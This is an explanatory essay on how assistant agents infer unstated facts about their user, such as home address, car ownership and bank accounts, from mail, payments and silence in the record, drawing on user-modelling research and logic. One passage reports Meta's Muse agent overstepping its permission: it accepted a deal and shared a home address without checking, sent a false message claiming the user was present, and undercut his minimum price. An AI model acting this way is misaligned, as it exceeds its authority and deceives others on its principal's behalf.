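# How assistant agents should infer facts about their principal that nobody ever states

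## What an assistant is told and what it has to work out

An assistant agent is a computer program that carries out everyday tasks for one person, such as answering mail, booking travel, renewing subscriptions and paying fees. Most current agents run on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but an agent works in a loop and can take many steps between instructions. The person it acts for is its *principal*, a term from the law of agency, where a principal authorises someone else to act and is generally bound by what they do.

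Nearly every task depends on facts about the principal, and principals state very few of them. People who ask for a dentist's appointment do not say which city they live in, whether they drive, or which insurers they have never dealt with. A human assistant learns these facts over months in the same office, but a program has to infer them from whatever it can access, and then decide what to do when a request does not fit what it inferred.

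### The basic terms

The *record* is everything about the principal that the agent can read: mail, calendar, chats, files, photographs, payments. A *trace* is an item in the record that a fact tends to leave behind. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives an example. Woodward, a Google vice president responsible for the Gemini assistant, was in the queue at a tyre shop and needed the licence plate number of the family minivan. Gemini found it in a photograph and also helped identify the van's exact trim by searching Gmail. Nobody took that photograph or sent those emails to inform an assistant. Most traces are likewise by-products of doing something else.

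*Silence* is the absence from the record of the traces a fact would tend to leave. If a mailbox contains no insurance bill, garage receipt or registration reminder, there is silence about a car. Most people's mail also contains nothing about whether they like plums, but an agent learns nothing from that, because liking plums generates no paperwork.

The *inferred profile* is the set of facts about the principal that the agent has worked out without the principal stating them. Its entries can be positive (drives a minivan) or negative (has no account at a certain bank). A *precondition* is something that must be true for an action to make sense. For example, a bank account must exist before anyone can close it. The difficult situations arise when the inferred profile contradicts an action's precondition.

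### Statements, traces and silence

An agent can base a belief about its principal on what the principal said, on traces of what the principal did, or on what the principal didn't say. These grounds deserve different amounts of trust and fail in different ways.

The simplest case is a fact the principal states. A principal who tells the agent that they do not eat meat has settled the matter, at least until they change their mind. Much of the weakness is in how the software handles the statement afterwards. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on the Gemini feature in the tyre shop example, describes a user who tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

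Traces are far more plentiful, but each one needs interpreting. In another of Venkatachary's examples, Gemini finds a receipt for heavy metal tickets and starts suggesting concerts, but the user had bought the tickets as a birthday present for a brother. Elsewhere, a user buys the first book in a series, returns it the next day, and gets a recommendation for the sequel. Woodward adds a parent who appears in hundreds of photographs at a golf course but is there out of love for their son, not for golf. These events all happened, and the mistake lies in inferring the wrong fact about the person from them.

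Silence is usually weaker evidence than either, but for some questions the agent has little else. People don't mention banks they have never used, and not having an account produces no receipts. An agent that believes its principal has no account at a particular bank nearly always believes it because it searched and found nothing. The account may not exist, or the agent's records may be too incomplete to show it. Venkatachary warns that when a user wants a summary of last month's activities, Gemini may have information on only a fraction of them. An agent that treated that fraction as complete would underestimate how much its principal had done.

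A less obvious version of the same problem appears in that paper. Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner whom the user has since divorced. One possible explanation is that the mailbox still contains old traces of the marriage but no email announcing its end, and the software in effect treats the lack of an announcement as a sign that nothing has changed. Silence can therefore lead an agent to deny something true or to keep believing something that is no longer true.

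An assistant's own memory can also mix statements with inferences, since some products store details without being asked. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, a critical essay on how AI companies market memory, Gaertner (2026) argues that what goes into such a log is "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". An agent that finds a home city in its memory therefore cannot assume that the principal ever named one.

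### What assistants can read in late 2026

How much an agent can infer depends on the product and on which accounts the user has connected. Past conversations are the most basic source. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists saved memories, custom instructions, library files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region. Claude also keeps a memory, which is on by default for personal plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude never saves some information there, even on request, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers and immigration status, so an agent can't tell from a missing account number whether the user has an account.

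Mail and calendars hold much more information about a user. Claude can search a user's Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive (Anthropic, *Use Google Workspace connectors*). ChatGPT added Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar on October 27 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*). Gemini can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search history if the user turns the connection on. Google extended a version of this within its conversational search product to nearly 200 countries and territories, with no subscription required (*100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, 2026).

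Landymore's *The Amount Google's AI Knows About You* recounts a test by the journalist Pranav Dixit that shows what a model can do by combining these sources. Dixit asked Gemini for sightseeing ideas for his parents. It suggested museums and gardens because it had inferred that they had already done plenty of hiking on earlier visits. It cited emails, photographs of a forest, a parking reservation and a search for "easy hikes for seniors", none of which was enough on its own to settle the question. Gemini also found the date his car insurance was due for renewal.

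Most recently, users in the United States have been able to link bank accounts and a credit report to ChatGPT, which can then review their spending, subscriptions, bills and balances. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the connection is read-only, so ChatGPT cannot use it to move money or to open or close an account. The feature has also been rolling out to free users since October 2.

Other products also act on a person's behalf. Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026, and Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* lists email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and smart-home services among the apps Muse can connect to. OpenAI introduced its own always-on agents, called dots, on September 29. An agent can't always read what it can act on. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can use a person's stored credentials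 without seeing them, and it cannot see their payment methods. Permission to pay with a card is separate from permission to read its statement, and only reading the statement adds traces to the record.

All of these records have holes, and the companies document many of them:

- Claude can reach only the one Google account that the user has connected. When it reads a Drive file it extracts the text and skips any images, so a scanned vehicle title pasted into a document would be invisible to it.
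- Meta's assistant for its smart glasses stores calendar events only from the past few months and the next few, and Meta can retrieve them only from calendars the user has selected.
- A bank may share balances with ChatGPT but not the full transaction history, and OpenAI warns that missing accounts can distort the results.

Even if the record were complete, the model might not read all of it. Gemini 3, the model behind Google's feature at its launch, can take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and Venkatachary notes that a user's mail and photographs alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude. The system therefore searches for pieces that look relevant and passes those to the model. When an agent reports that it found no sign of a car, evidence of one may still be in an email that the search did not return.

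The record can also include information about people other than the principal. In the Associated Press story *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), the security researcher Veronica Rivera points out that an inbox holds messages from friends and family. Rivera is worried about privacy, since those people never agreed to have an agent read their messages. But an agent could also mistake facts about them for facts about the principal. For example, an insurance document in the principal's inbox may be for a sister's car.

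### Maya and her agent

Maya is an invented principal. Her agent can read the last 24 months of her mail and calendar, and the transactions on one payment card. It can't see what she pays for in cash or with another card, post that comes on paper, or mail sent to someone she lives with, unless these come up in her own messages. Her agent faces three situations.

| Case | What reaches the agent | What the next step takes to be true | What the record holds |
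|---|---|---|---|
| A | Maya asks it to renew the $30 parking permit for her car | Maya has a car | No trace of a car |
| B | An email states that Maya's account at a named bank is locked | Maya has an account at that bank | No trace of such an account, apart from the email itself |
| C | Maya asks it to send a parcel "home" | The agent knows which address she means | Traces of two addresses |

In case A, the agent has to weigh silence against Maya's own words. She mentioned her car, and she is presumably the best authority on whether she has one. Little money is at risk. In case B, Maya has said nothing. The claim comes from whoever wrote the email, and the agent has to decide what the email is evidence of. Real banks send such messages to customers, and criminals send them to people who have never been customers, so the same text could be evidence of an account or of an attempted fraud.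 A mistake could also cost well over $30, whether the agent trusts a fake email or dismisses a real one, because a person whose account really is locked needs to know.

In Case C, Maya's instruction is sincere and clear to her, and the record contains plenty of relevant material, but some of it fits one address and some fits the other. She means a specific address by "home" but did not spell it out because she did not think she needed to.

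### Why the agent can neither ask about everything nor assume everything

An agent that avoided inference by asking about everything would ask too many questions. To renew Maya's permit, it would need to confirm that she has a car, that the number plate on the permit is still correct, that she still lives in the parking zone, that nobody has already renewed the permit, and that the card on file will work. Most of these five questions have obvious answers, and Maya could have filled in the form for the $30 permit herself in less time.

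Products that ask for approval by default tend to let users turn the prompts off. Claude asks before it sends an email, but in Auto mode such actions can go ahead unless an automated check flags them as risky. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some risky actions. Muse lets users grant a standing "always allow" permission. These options suggest that the companies expect people to tire of constant prompts, but they don't show how many people use them.

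Approval prompts also focus on the wrong thing for this purpose. When the agent asks Maya, "Renew the parking permit for $30?", it directs her attention to the action and the price. It doesn't tell her that it has seen no evidence of a car, the one fact that might make her reconsider.

An assistant that assumes everything does no better. Grantham-Philips reports that Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when the buyer arrived late at night.

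The episode contains several different failures. The address was correct, and Robb had supplied it as a pickup location. He had also granted an "always allow" permission, but he expected the agent to check with him before it used the address or accepted an offer. The message saying he was there was false. Nothing in the published account suggests that Muse had evidence of where he was, and it apparently sent the usual reply for a pickup. With another item, Muse seems to have told a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, disregarding what he had told it. Better inference would have helped with the message but done little for the price, and the address raises a question about permission more than one about fact.

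An agent could instead trust its inferred profile over the request. Based on two years of mail and one card, it would tell Maya that she has no car and decline to renew the permit. If she does have a car, the agent has contradicted her about what she owns and left her with a permit that is about to lapse.

So the agent has to assume that some preconditions hold and ask about others. Choosing which ones to ask about also takes inference. To pick the one question worth asking Maya out of the five about her permit, the agent must already have some idea which answer is in doubt.

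## Reading the traces a principal leaves: home, possessions and accounts

To choose the right question for Maya, her agent needs a decent picture of her. Computer scientists call building such a picture *user modelling*. Grundy, which Elaine Rich described in 1979, was one of the earliest programs to do it. It recommended novels, as a librarian would. It had new readers describe themselves in a few words, then matched the words to stereotypes, which were bundles of traits that Rich expected to occur together. The word "athletic", for example, triggered the stereotype of a sporty person, which included a taste for thrills. Grundy stored each trait with its source and a numerical confidence rating. When a reader turned a book down, Grundy prompted them for the reason and revised the traits. Readers liked its suggestions more often than books it picked at random.

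Grundy could use only what readers told it directly, and Rich had to write its stereotypes by hand. Later systems learned from behaviour, but usually within one application. The survey *User Modeling and User Profiling* (2024) includes models of students that combine teachers' expertise with learned probabilities, and profiles that websites build from visitors' clicks. None of these systems could have inferred from a garage invoice that someone had a car, unless a programmer had planned for such invoices.

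Language models removed that limit. Their training text contains so many associations between how people live and what they write, buy and ask that they can draw a conclusion from almost any item in a record. But they still rely on stereotypes, and these are harder to inspect than Grundy's stereotype of a sporty person, which Rich could open in a file and correct.

### Sentences with a confidence attached

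Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that is close to what an assistant agent needs. Their general user model, or GUM, is a list of plain English sentences about one person, which they call propositions. It takes in emails, notifications or screenshots and works in stages:

1. A filter decides whether the person would object to the system keeping an item, and blocks the item if so.
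2. A language model writes out what the item suggests about the person, turns that into a proposition, and rates its own confidence from 1 to 10. A wedding invitation on the screen gives "invited to friend's wedding" full confidence. "Needs to buy or rent a suit" gets 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, because nothing on the screen mentions a suit.
3. A search finds older propositions on the same subject.
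4. The model compares old and new, rewrites the proposition and rates it again.

Every proposition stays linked to the items that support it, which matters because an agent may later have to explain how it inferred where Maya lives.

The last stage deserves some suspicion. In the paper's example, one proposition is that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, and another is that the user messages such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each has a confidence of 6. The revised proposition is that recipes regularly distract the user, with a confidence of 10. It is broader than either of the originals, yet its confidence is higher. Two traces that agree should raise confidence in what they have in common, which here is an interest in ice cream.

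To test the system, 18 people fed it their last 200 emails from Gmail's primary inbox and then judged a sample of the propositions it produced. They rated 76.15% as accurate, including every one with the top confidence score. Shaikh and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning how closely the system's stated confidence matched how often it was right. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, and a version that couldn't search its older propositions scored 0.36. Most of the error came from underconfidence.

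The Brier score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the 0.18 or so a forecaster would have got by giving every proposition the same 76%. The confidence numbers therefore added little information beyond the overall hit rate, except perhaps at the very top of the scale. In a second trial, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. Accuracy was 79%, but the Brier score rose to 0.28, which is worse than saying 50% every time. Since the system again tended to be underconfident, a developer could probably fix much of this by comparing past confidence numbers with outcomes and raising them to match. An agent that relied on the uncorrected numbers would ask Maya about many things it already had right.

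The accuracy figure also mixes different kinds of claims. Participants confirmed that they were annoyed by one website's notifications, or that they knew investments can lose money, and the second is true of nearly anyone who invests. Inferring someone's address correctly is a much stricter test. Some participants said the inbox they had used didn't represent their lives, and the system sometimes overemphasized one hobby or recent purchase. It used Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024. A current model would probably write better propositions, but it would still be limited to the same inbox.

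### What ordinary text gives away

People can reveal a lot about themselves in ordinary online comments. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 comments from 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer attributes such as location, income and age. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. Human readers had supplied the correct answers by studying the same profiles, so the figure applies only to people whose comments revealed such details.

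Models have improved a lot since then, and users can now ask a chatbot directly what it has inferred about them. Brian X. Chen's column *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you*, which The Star carried in July 2026, explains how. Forward Future's *Your chatbot has a file on you* describes what such prompts produced. One chatbot had estimated a user's income level from a German car and a nanny's contract. Another correctly guessed a researcher's age from an old conversation about paperback editions of *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Gemini inferred that one man lived in the Oakland hills rather than downtown because he had asked about repainting a patio table and owned a motorcycle. It reasoned that garages and driveways are uncommon in high-density housing.

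Forward Future does not report whether the man lived in the hills, but the guess was sensible. Grundy would have made it in the same way if Rich had written a stereotype for people with patio tables. But plenty of people keep a motorcycle on the street, and the table could have stood on a balcony or belonged to someone else. Even if Gemini was right, it had identified only a district, which might be enough to recommend a hardware shop but not to post a parcel. One delivery receipt would have shown more about where he lived than the table and the motorcycle together.

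Recent benchmarks suggest that current systems have more trouble using a fact at the right moment than storing it. *DynamicMem* (2026) tests memory systems on user profiles scattered across traces from different applications. The systems scored between 52% and 57% on fill-in-the-blank questions that named a user's habit. With the same memory available, they scored between 5% and 10% when given only a scene in which the habit was relevant. For example, on a Sunday morning with coffee just poured, the right response was to bring up the user's weekly budget review. Scores on the scene task were higher for personal attributes, between 39% and 50%.

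Results were similarly modest on *HABIT-Bench* (2026), which asks systems to infer habits from weak evidence over a long period and then use them to make decisions. With one Qwen model, the best of eight memory methods chose correctly 33.06% of the time, and plain keyword search over past sessions did so 32.50% of the time. Memory helped considerably with food and travel, but in finance all eight methods did worse than the 23.54% the model scored with no memory.

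Some evidence also suggests that it is more useful for an agent to store the items behind a conclusion, such as an insurance bill, than the conclusion itself, such as "drives a car". *BehaviorMem* (2026) built user memories from real shopping histories and then removed parts of them. On tasks that required remembering, removing the explicit facts about behaviour cut recall, the share of correct targets the system recovered, from 0.612 to 0.529, while removing the characteristics the system had inferred cut it only to 0.602. On tasks that required inference, removing the inferred characteristics lowered recall only slightly, from 0.443 to 0.432.

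### Whose fact is it?

Most of the serious mistakes in reading traces come from attributing a real event to the wrong person. A receipt shows that somebody paid for something, but not who asked for it, received it or uses it now, and these can be four different people. The heavy metal tickets in Google's paper were a present for a brother. A laptop bought on someone's card may belong to their employer, who reimbursed them two weeks later, and a couple may buy everything for the house through whichever account is logged in.

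*HabitusMem* (2026), a study of how agents track changing preferences, includes a small experiment on gifts that uses ten pairs of nearly identical statements. In one pair, the user has either picked up jasmine tea and loved it, or picked it up as a birthday present for a sister who loves it. One model wrote a memory of the history, and a model then used that memory to answer a question. Every answer was correct when the item was for the user. When it was a gift, Qwen answered none of the ten questions correctly and DeepSeek answered one.

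A manual check found the gift and the sister in all ten memories, whichever model had written them, so the answering model had the information and gave the item-based answer anyway. The scores can't serve as an error rate for attribution, because each history also contained an earlier statement of the user's own interest in the item. Answering that the user likes jasmine tea was therefore not unreasonable, even though the answer key marked it wrong. Still, the experiment shows that writing "gift" in a memory is not enough to change how an agent uses that memory.

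Google's warning about golf photographs concerns an earlier stage, where the model never learns why the pictures were taken. Woodward uses them as an example of Gemini's trouble with nuance in a user's interests, which is a separate problem from "over-personalization", where it connects unrelated topics. According to MediaPost, the user can correct the mistake by telling Gemini that they don't love golf. That works if the mistake shows up as an odd suggestion, but a parent who never sees a golf-themed holiday plan has no reason to raise the subject. MediaPost also describes a fault that Google calls "tunnel vision", where the model relies too heavily on an inference where it isn't appropriate. For instance, someone's fondness for coffee shops may dominate the plan for a trip to Australia. The fact is correct and belongs to the right person, but it has little to do with the task.

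Repeated evidence can reveal a pattern without showing whom it concerns. *CUE-Mem* (2026) is a benchmark of facts that users never mention but that recur in the background of the pictures and recordings they share. Its histories average about 32 sessions and 136 such items, so a system has many chances to notice a pattern. But a dog that barks in the background of every voice message could live next door. Hundreds of golf photographs are no better than ten at showing whether the principal likes golf if their son's hobby would explain them all.

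A second trace helps if it depends on the person's role. The name on an invoice, a gift message, an expense claim or a delivery to someone else's address can distinguish the buyer from the user. The agent should record these roles separately (paid by Maya, for her sister, used by her sister) and leave a role blank if the evidence does not settle it. Its conclusion should also be no more specific than the evidence supports. For example, it can record that someone close to Maya has a dog, which will stop it from registering the dog in Maya's name.

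### Where the principal lives

The agent first collects every address in the record and merges different spellings of the same place. For each address, it then notes the names that appear with it, the kinds of trace it comes from, and its first and last dates.

Bills for electricity, water or broadband are usually the best evidence of where a principal lives, because they arrive regularly and are for a service somebody uses at that address. They can mislead when the principal is a landlord or pays for a student child. Deliveries are more frequent but less reliable, since people also send parcels to offices, lockers and neighbours. If the agent has access to a phone's location, the place where the phone spends most nights is strong evidence of where its owner sleeps, though for a nurse who works nights that place could be a hospital. The three together are much better than any one of them,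 because they go wrong for different reasons. For example, a landlord's phone location would show that they don't sleep at the flat they get bills for.

An agent needs dates to tell a current home from a former one. Suppose someone received 60 parcels at an old flat over 20 months, then eight at a new one over the next four. Counting parcels would pick the old flat, although nothing has gone there since the move. The agent should instead look for signs of a changeover, such as a final electricity bill at one address and a first one at another, perhaps with a removal company's invoice in between, and deliveries that switch at about the same time.

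An agent can correct for outdated traces by favouring recent evidence, but this is easy to overdo. Shaikh and colleagues multiply the relevance of each proposition by exp(−2αt), where t is its age in days and α is a score for how quickly that kind of fact goes stale. If α runs from 0.1 to 1, even the most durable fact keeps only about 0.25% of its weight after 30 days. That suits a system that infers what someone is doing this afternoon, but it would rank yesterday's hotel booking far above last month's electricity bill as evidence of a home address. Their system lets an application switch the discount off, and an agent looking for a home address should do so. It should then keep the address it has until it finds evidence of a move.

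Some people have two homes, such as a student who sleeps at one address during term and votes from another. The agent should keep both addresses, with the dates and uses of each, and choose between them only when a task requires it. A parking permit application needs the address the council recognises, while tonight's groceries should go to wherever the person will be.

### What the principal owns

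An agent can use records to tell whether its principal still owns something. A purchase marks the start of ownership, upkeep and insurance suggest it continues, and a sale, return or scrapping marks its end. The most recent record counts for more than the most impressive one. For example, a car wash last week is better evidence that someone still drives a car than a dealer's invoice from 2023, even though the invoice is better evidence that they once bought one.

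Purchases have the attribution problems already described. Upkeep has fewer, since people seldom pay to service something they gave away, although a parent may pay for a daughter's tyres. Insurance is often the best trace, because a policy tends to list the item, the people it covers and the period. An agent that finds a renewal date, as Gemini did in Landymore's account, can infer that the principal probably has a car and knows when to check that conclusion again. The renewal notice should also carry a name the agent can compare with the principal's.

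Agents are most likely to miss the disposal stage. A shop sends an invoice, but a man who sells his old car to a neighbour for cash may leave only a cancelled insurance policy and a small refund. Agents should therefore search for signs of endings, including cancellations, refunds and messages arranging a collection. They should also not close an entry too early. In one case Forward Future describes, a chatbot predicted from a user's frugal shopping and careful research that he was about to downsize something big. The prediction was good, since he had suggested to his wife days before that they sell his car, but he still owned it.

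A principal may drive a vehicle for years without owning it, such as a leased car, a company van or a parent's hatchback. Often an agent only needs to know what the principal drives, for example to book a parking space, but it needs to know who owns the vehicle before selling it. The profile should therefore hold "drives" and "owns" as separate entries, and an agent with evidence for only one shouldn't fill in the other.

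Browsing for an item is weak evidence of whether someone owns it. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* includes the proposition that the user owns no suitable formal wear, inferred from recent visits to clothing sites with a confidence of 0.6. Someone who looks at suits may own none, or may own two that no longer fit. The proposition also rests partly on the lack of any sign of a suit, and inferring from missing traces requires more care than inferring from existing ones.

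### Where the principal has accounts

To infer whether the principal has an account somewhere, the agent can ask whether each item could exist without one. Marketing mail could, because banks, airlines and shops also write to people they want as customers, often by first name and in a familiar tone. A notice that a statement is ready is better evidence, but criminals fake those notices too. A statement whose transactions match payments elsewhere in the record is strong evidence, since a stranger would have had to know about the payments. So is a successful login that the principal made in their own browser, provided the site was real.

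It is therefore useful for the agent to check evidence in order. It starts with two-sided evidence, such as a transfer that leaves one account and arrives in another on the same day. It then looks at events the principal started, such as a password reset they requested, followed by a successful login. It looks last at mail that arrived unprompted, such as the email about Maya's locked account in case B, and treats such mail as a reason to search further, never as proof.

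The email trial that Shaikh and colleagues ran shows what happens without such an order. Participants left Gmail's Promotions and Social tabs out of the export, which should have removed much of the marketing. But one participant found that the system had treated the subject of a phishing email as the participant's own interest, with what they called "a decently high confidence rating". Another participant's model inferred that they were probably a frequent traveller because they had engaged with emails about airline transfer bonuses and credit card rewards, and the participant confirmed this. But people who read offers for a rewards card do not necessarily hold one, so an agent that added the card to the profile would be guessing.

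The best evidence can also be too sensitive to store. The privacy filter in the same system rightly blocks an observation when the user types a banking password, but that observation is also the clearest sign that the user has an account at that bank. An agent can keep the evidence without the password by recording only that its principal signed in to the bank on a certain date. If it works from screen recordings, it should also check that the login happened, because Shaikh and colleagues found that their system occasionally invented applications that weren't on the user's computer.

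A person can also operate an account without owning it. The treasurer of a choir sees the choir's statements, and an office manager logs in to the company's bank every morning. Both would pass every test above, but a full statement includes the account holder's name, which shows who owns the account. An agent should also check whether an account has been closed, just as it would check whether a car has been sold, by looking for a closing letter, a final statement or a last transfer that empties the balance.

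### Sending Maya's parcel

In case C, Maya asks her agent to send a parcel "home", and her record has traces of two addresses. Suppose that they look like this:

| Trace | Flat in Alder Street | House in Mill Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills in Maya's name | Monthly for the last 14 months | None |
| Parcels for Maya | Most weeks for the last 14 months | Most weeks before that, none since |
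| Parcels from Maya to someone else | None | Four, all to a woman with Maya's surname |
| "Home" in Maya's own messages | "Home by 7", on weekdays | "Home for Christmas", with a train ticket |

There is little doubt that Maya lives in the Alder Street flat. The bills and deliveries there began 14 months ago, just as her own deliveries to the Mill Lane house stopped, so the agent can record the flat as her current home and the house as a former one. The four later parcels to Mill Lane don't change this, because they were for somebody else, most likely a relative who still lives there.

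An agent that stopped at this point would send the parcel to Alder Street, which might well be wrong, because Maya calls both places "home". Which one she means here depends on what she is trying to do, not just on where she lives, and most of the evidence of her purpose is outside her address history. So the agent should consider what she is sending and why. If she is at a conference and wants her walking boots out of her suitcase, she means the flat. If she bought a scarf yesterday and her calendar has "Mum's birthday" on Friday, she almost certainly means Mill Lane. Her past parcels also suggest Mill Lane, since every one she has sent to either address went there. But there have been only four, and people rarely post things to themselves, so the pattern would look the same whatever she calls the flat.

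If neither the contents nor the calendar helps, the agent should ask, "To Alder Street or to Mill Lane?", which Maya can answer in two words. Asking "What is your home address?" would make her type out something the agent already has, and she might give the address of the flat out of habit. Asking takes a few seconds, while a wrong guess would mean several days' delay and a second payment for postage.

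If Maya replies "Mill Lane", the agent should send this parcel there and note that she sometimes calls that house home. It shouldn't conclude that she has moved back, and should still send next week's groceries to the flat.

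## When silence in the record counts as evidence

Maya's record held plenty of evidence about the parcel. In the other two cases, her agent has searched and found no trace of a car, and no trace of a bank account apart from the email about it. There may be no car and no account, or the agent may have looked where the evidence would never have turned up.

People face the same problem when they search their own memories. In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) describe asking a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was quite certain he hadn't, and explained, "It's not something that one would forget." If they had asked about an undersecretary in the diplomatic corps, his failure to remember a meeting would have been much weaker evidence that he hadn't met one, because people do forget undersecretaries.

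### "If it were true, I would know"

Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, gives the standard example of this reasoning:

1. If I had an older brother, I would know of him.
2. I know of no older brother.
3. So I have no older brother.

The computer scientist Robert Moore called this *autoepistemic reasoning*, meaning reasoning from one's own beliefs and the gaps in them. In *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (1985), he built a logic for it that models an ideally rational agent. The logic is *nonmonotonic*, which means that new information can remove a conclusion, whereas adding a premise in ordinary logic never undoes a proof. Someone who has concluded that they have no older brother must give that up if they find his birth certificate, and an agent that has concluded that its principal has no car must give that up when a garage invoice arrives.

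The argument is valid, so nearly all the risk lies in step 1. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, point out that such an inference can produce a false conclusion only if one of its premises was false. If a brother does turn up, perhaps because the parents gave him up for adoption years earlier, the person was wrong to think they would have known about him. A developer investigating a mistake can therefore start by checking the premises. An agent that wrongly decided Maya had no car probably reasoned correctly from a false belief about what her mailbox would contain.

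An agent could also conclude that Maya has no account at a small regional bank because hardly anyone does. This differs from arguing that the agent would know if she had one. Konolige (1988), in *On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic*, contrasts reasoning about what is normally the case with reasoning about what must be true if a certain fact is not known. The bank's small share of customers is evidence against an account even if the agent can read none of Maya's mail, but the argument that the agent would know becomes more convincing as it reads more. Both arguments bear on the answer, and probability theory offers a way to combine them.

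An agent should not assume, as a general rule, that it would know any fact about its principal that was true. Morbini and Schubert (2006), in *Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference*, argue against such blanket rules with an example about animals. Most people know at once that pigs have no wings, but are unsure about thrips, which are tiny insects. To rely on the rule "if any creature had wings, I would know", a person would have to be familiar with every creature on Earth. Even familiarity isn't enough, since many people who know pigs well could not say whether a pig has an appendix.

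Morbini and Schubert therefore gave their program, EPILOG, a much narrower rule: if EPILOG is familiar with a kind of animal, and that kind has a certain major body part, then EPILOG knows that it does. They also told EPILOG that it is familiar with pigs and that wings are a major body part. EPILOG found no knowledge of pigs having wings, so it answered that they have none. The rule gives no answer about thrips, which are unfamiliar, or about the appendix, which is not a major body part.

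Someone who remembers no ringing in the last ten minutes can conclude that the phone didn't ring, provided they were awake, within earshot and able to hear, and would still remember it. Even then they could be wrong, because a faulty phone might have rung too softly. Similarly, an agent that finds no record of an event can infer that it didn't happen, provided the agent searched the right mailbox, its connection worked and the search covered the right dates.

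### How much weight people give to silence

Gentner and Collins also tested what makes people trust this kind of inference. They gave 14 students short scenarios and had them rate how likely an event was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece has seen an oriole and a starling. The students rated how likely it was that she had also seen a robin, with and without being told that she didn't remember seeing one.

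On average, ratings fell from 1.26 to −0.78 when the memory was missing. They fell much further for memorable things, such as a robin or an elephant at the zoo (from 2.39 to −0.97), than for less memorable ones, such as a wren or a lynx (from 0.12 to −0.59). When the character had no memory of something, the average rating was −1.46 for an expert but −0.10, close to neutral, for a novice.

Both findings apply to an agent, except that it should consider how much paperwork a fact generates, not how important the fact is to the principal. People tend to remember what is striking, but a mailbox contains what somebody sent by email. A forgotten $4 subscription leaves a receipt there every month, while a first kiss may leave nothing.

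In a second experiment, also with 14 students, silence counted for less when the character remembered many similar things. The missing memory lowered ratings by 1.32 points with two similar items and by only 0.63 with five. Gentner and Collins had predicted the opposite, since remembering many similar things would suggest a good memory for the subject. They suspect that the longer list drew attention to the items themselves and away from what the character would have remembered.

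The students may have been responding to a real effect, though. If Maya's mailbox contained statements from five banks, it would show that bank mail reaches her there, which makes silence about a sixth bank stronger evidence that she has no account with it. But it would also show that she opens a lot of accounts, which makes a sixth more likely. An agent has to consider both effects. These experiments can't establish how much weight the silence should get, because they measured what people believe, not how often they are right.

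### Goldberg's conditions for good coverage

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg worked out when such an inference is reliable. One of his essays has the title *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, which is how most people reason about the news. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list his five conditions. Applied to Maya's car, they come out roughly as follows:

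- **Source existence.** Somebody writes to car owners about their cars, such as an insurer.
- **Reliable coverage.** If Maya had a car, these messages would reach the mailbox that the agent can read.
- **Sufficient interval.** Enough time has passed for at least one message to arrive. An annual insurance renewal needs a year.
- **Silence.** The agent has found no such message.
- **Receptivity.** The agent would have noticed one if it had been there.

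Goldberg holds that when all five conditions are met, the resulting belief is reliable enough to count as knowledge if it is also true. His sources investigate and report, as journalists do, but a mailbox does neither. Pedersen and Kallestrup therefore loosen the conditions, requiring the source to track whether the fact is true and to make evidence of it available.

They accept a further requirement from the philosopher Axel Gelfert, that whoever first picks up the evidence must pass it on. A national news agency may depend on a global agency, which depends on a reporter in the field. An agent depends on a similar chain. The insurer has to email the renewal to the account Maya connected, and she has to keep it. The search has to return it, and the model has to read it correctly. If any step fails, the agent sees no sign of a car, just as it would if Maya didn't have one.

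Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that when coverage is good, lacking enough evidence to justify believing something is enough to justify believing the opposite. In those cases, they reject the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Their argument depends entirely on good coverage, and nobody designed Maya's mailbox to provide it.

### Closed worlds, open worlds and partial completeness

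Some records are designed to be complete. Under the *closed-world assumption*, software treats whatever a record lacks as false. If an airline's timetable lists no flight from one city to another, the airline doesn't fly that route. Denecker and colleagues mention an airport customs database that, by convention, stores nationality only for passengers who are not American, so a blank in that field means "American". In teaching slides on default reasoning, Brachman and Levesque (2005) list the closed-world assumption as a convention for representing information, separately from the older-brother argument, which relies on familiarity.

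Under the *open-world assumption*, whatever is missing from the record remains unknown. This suits most of a person's life better than the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is missing as false. But an agent that applied the open-world assumption to everything could never conclude that its principal lacked anything, and would have to treat Maya as a possible customer of every bank in the country. An agent that applied the closed-world assumption to everything would be worse, since it would conclude that she had no dentist if she booked by phone.

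Database researchers have long worked between these extremes with *partial completeness*, where a record is complete for some questions and open for the rest. Maya's card transactions, for example, should include everything she paid for with that card in the last 24 months. If they show no garage, the agent can answer "no" when she asks whether she used the card at one in that time. It can't tell from the same list whether she has paid a garage at all, because she could have used cash or another card. Whether she has a car is a broader question still. An agent can easily answer the narrow question and report the result as the answer to the broad one.

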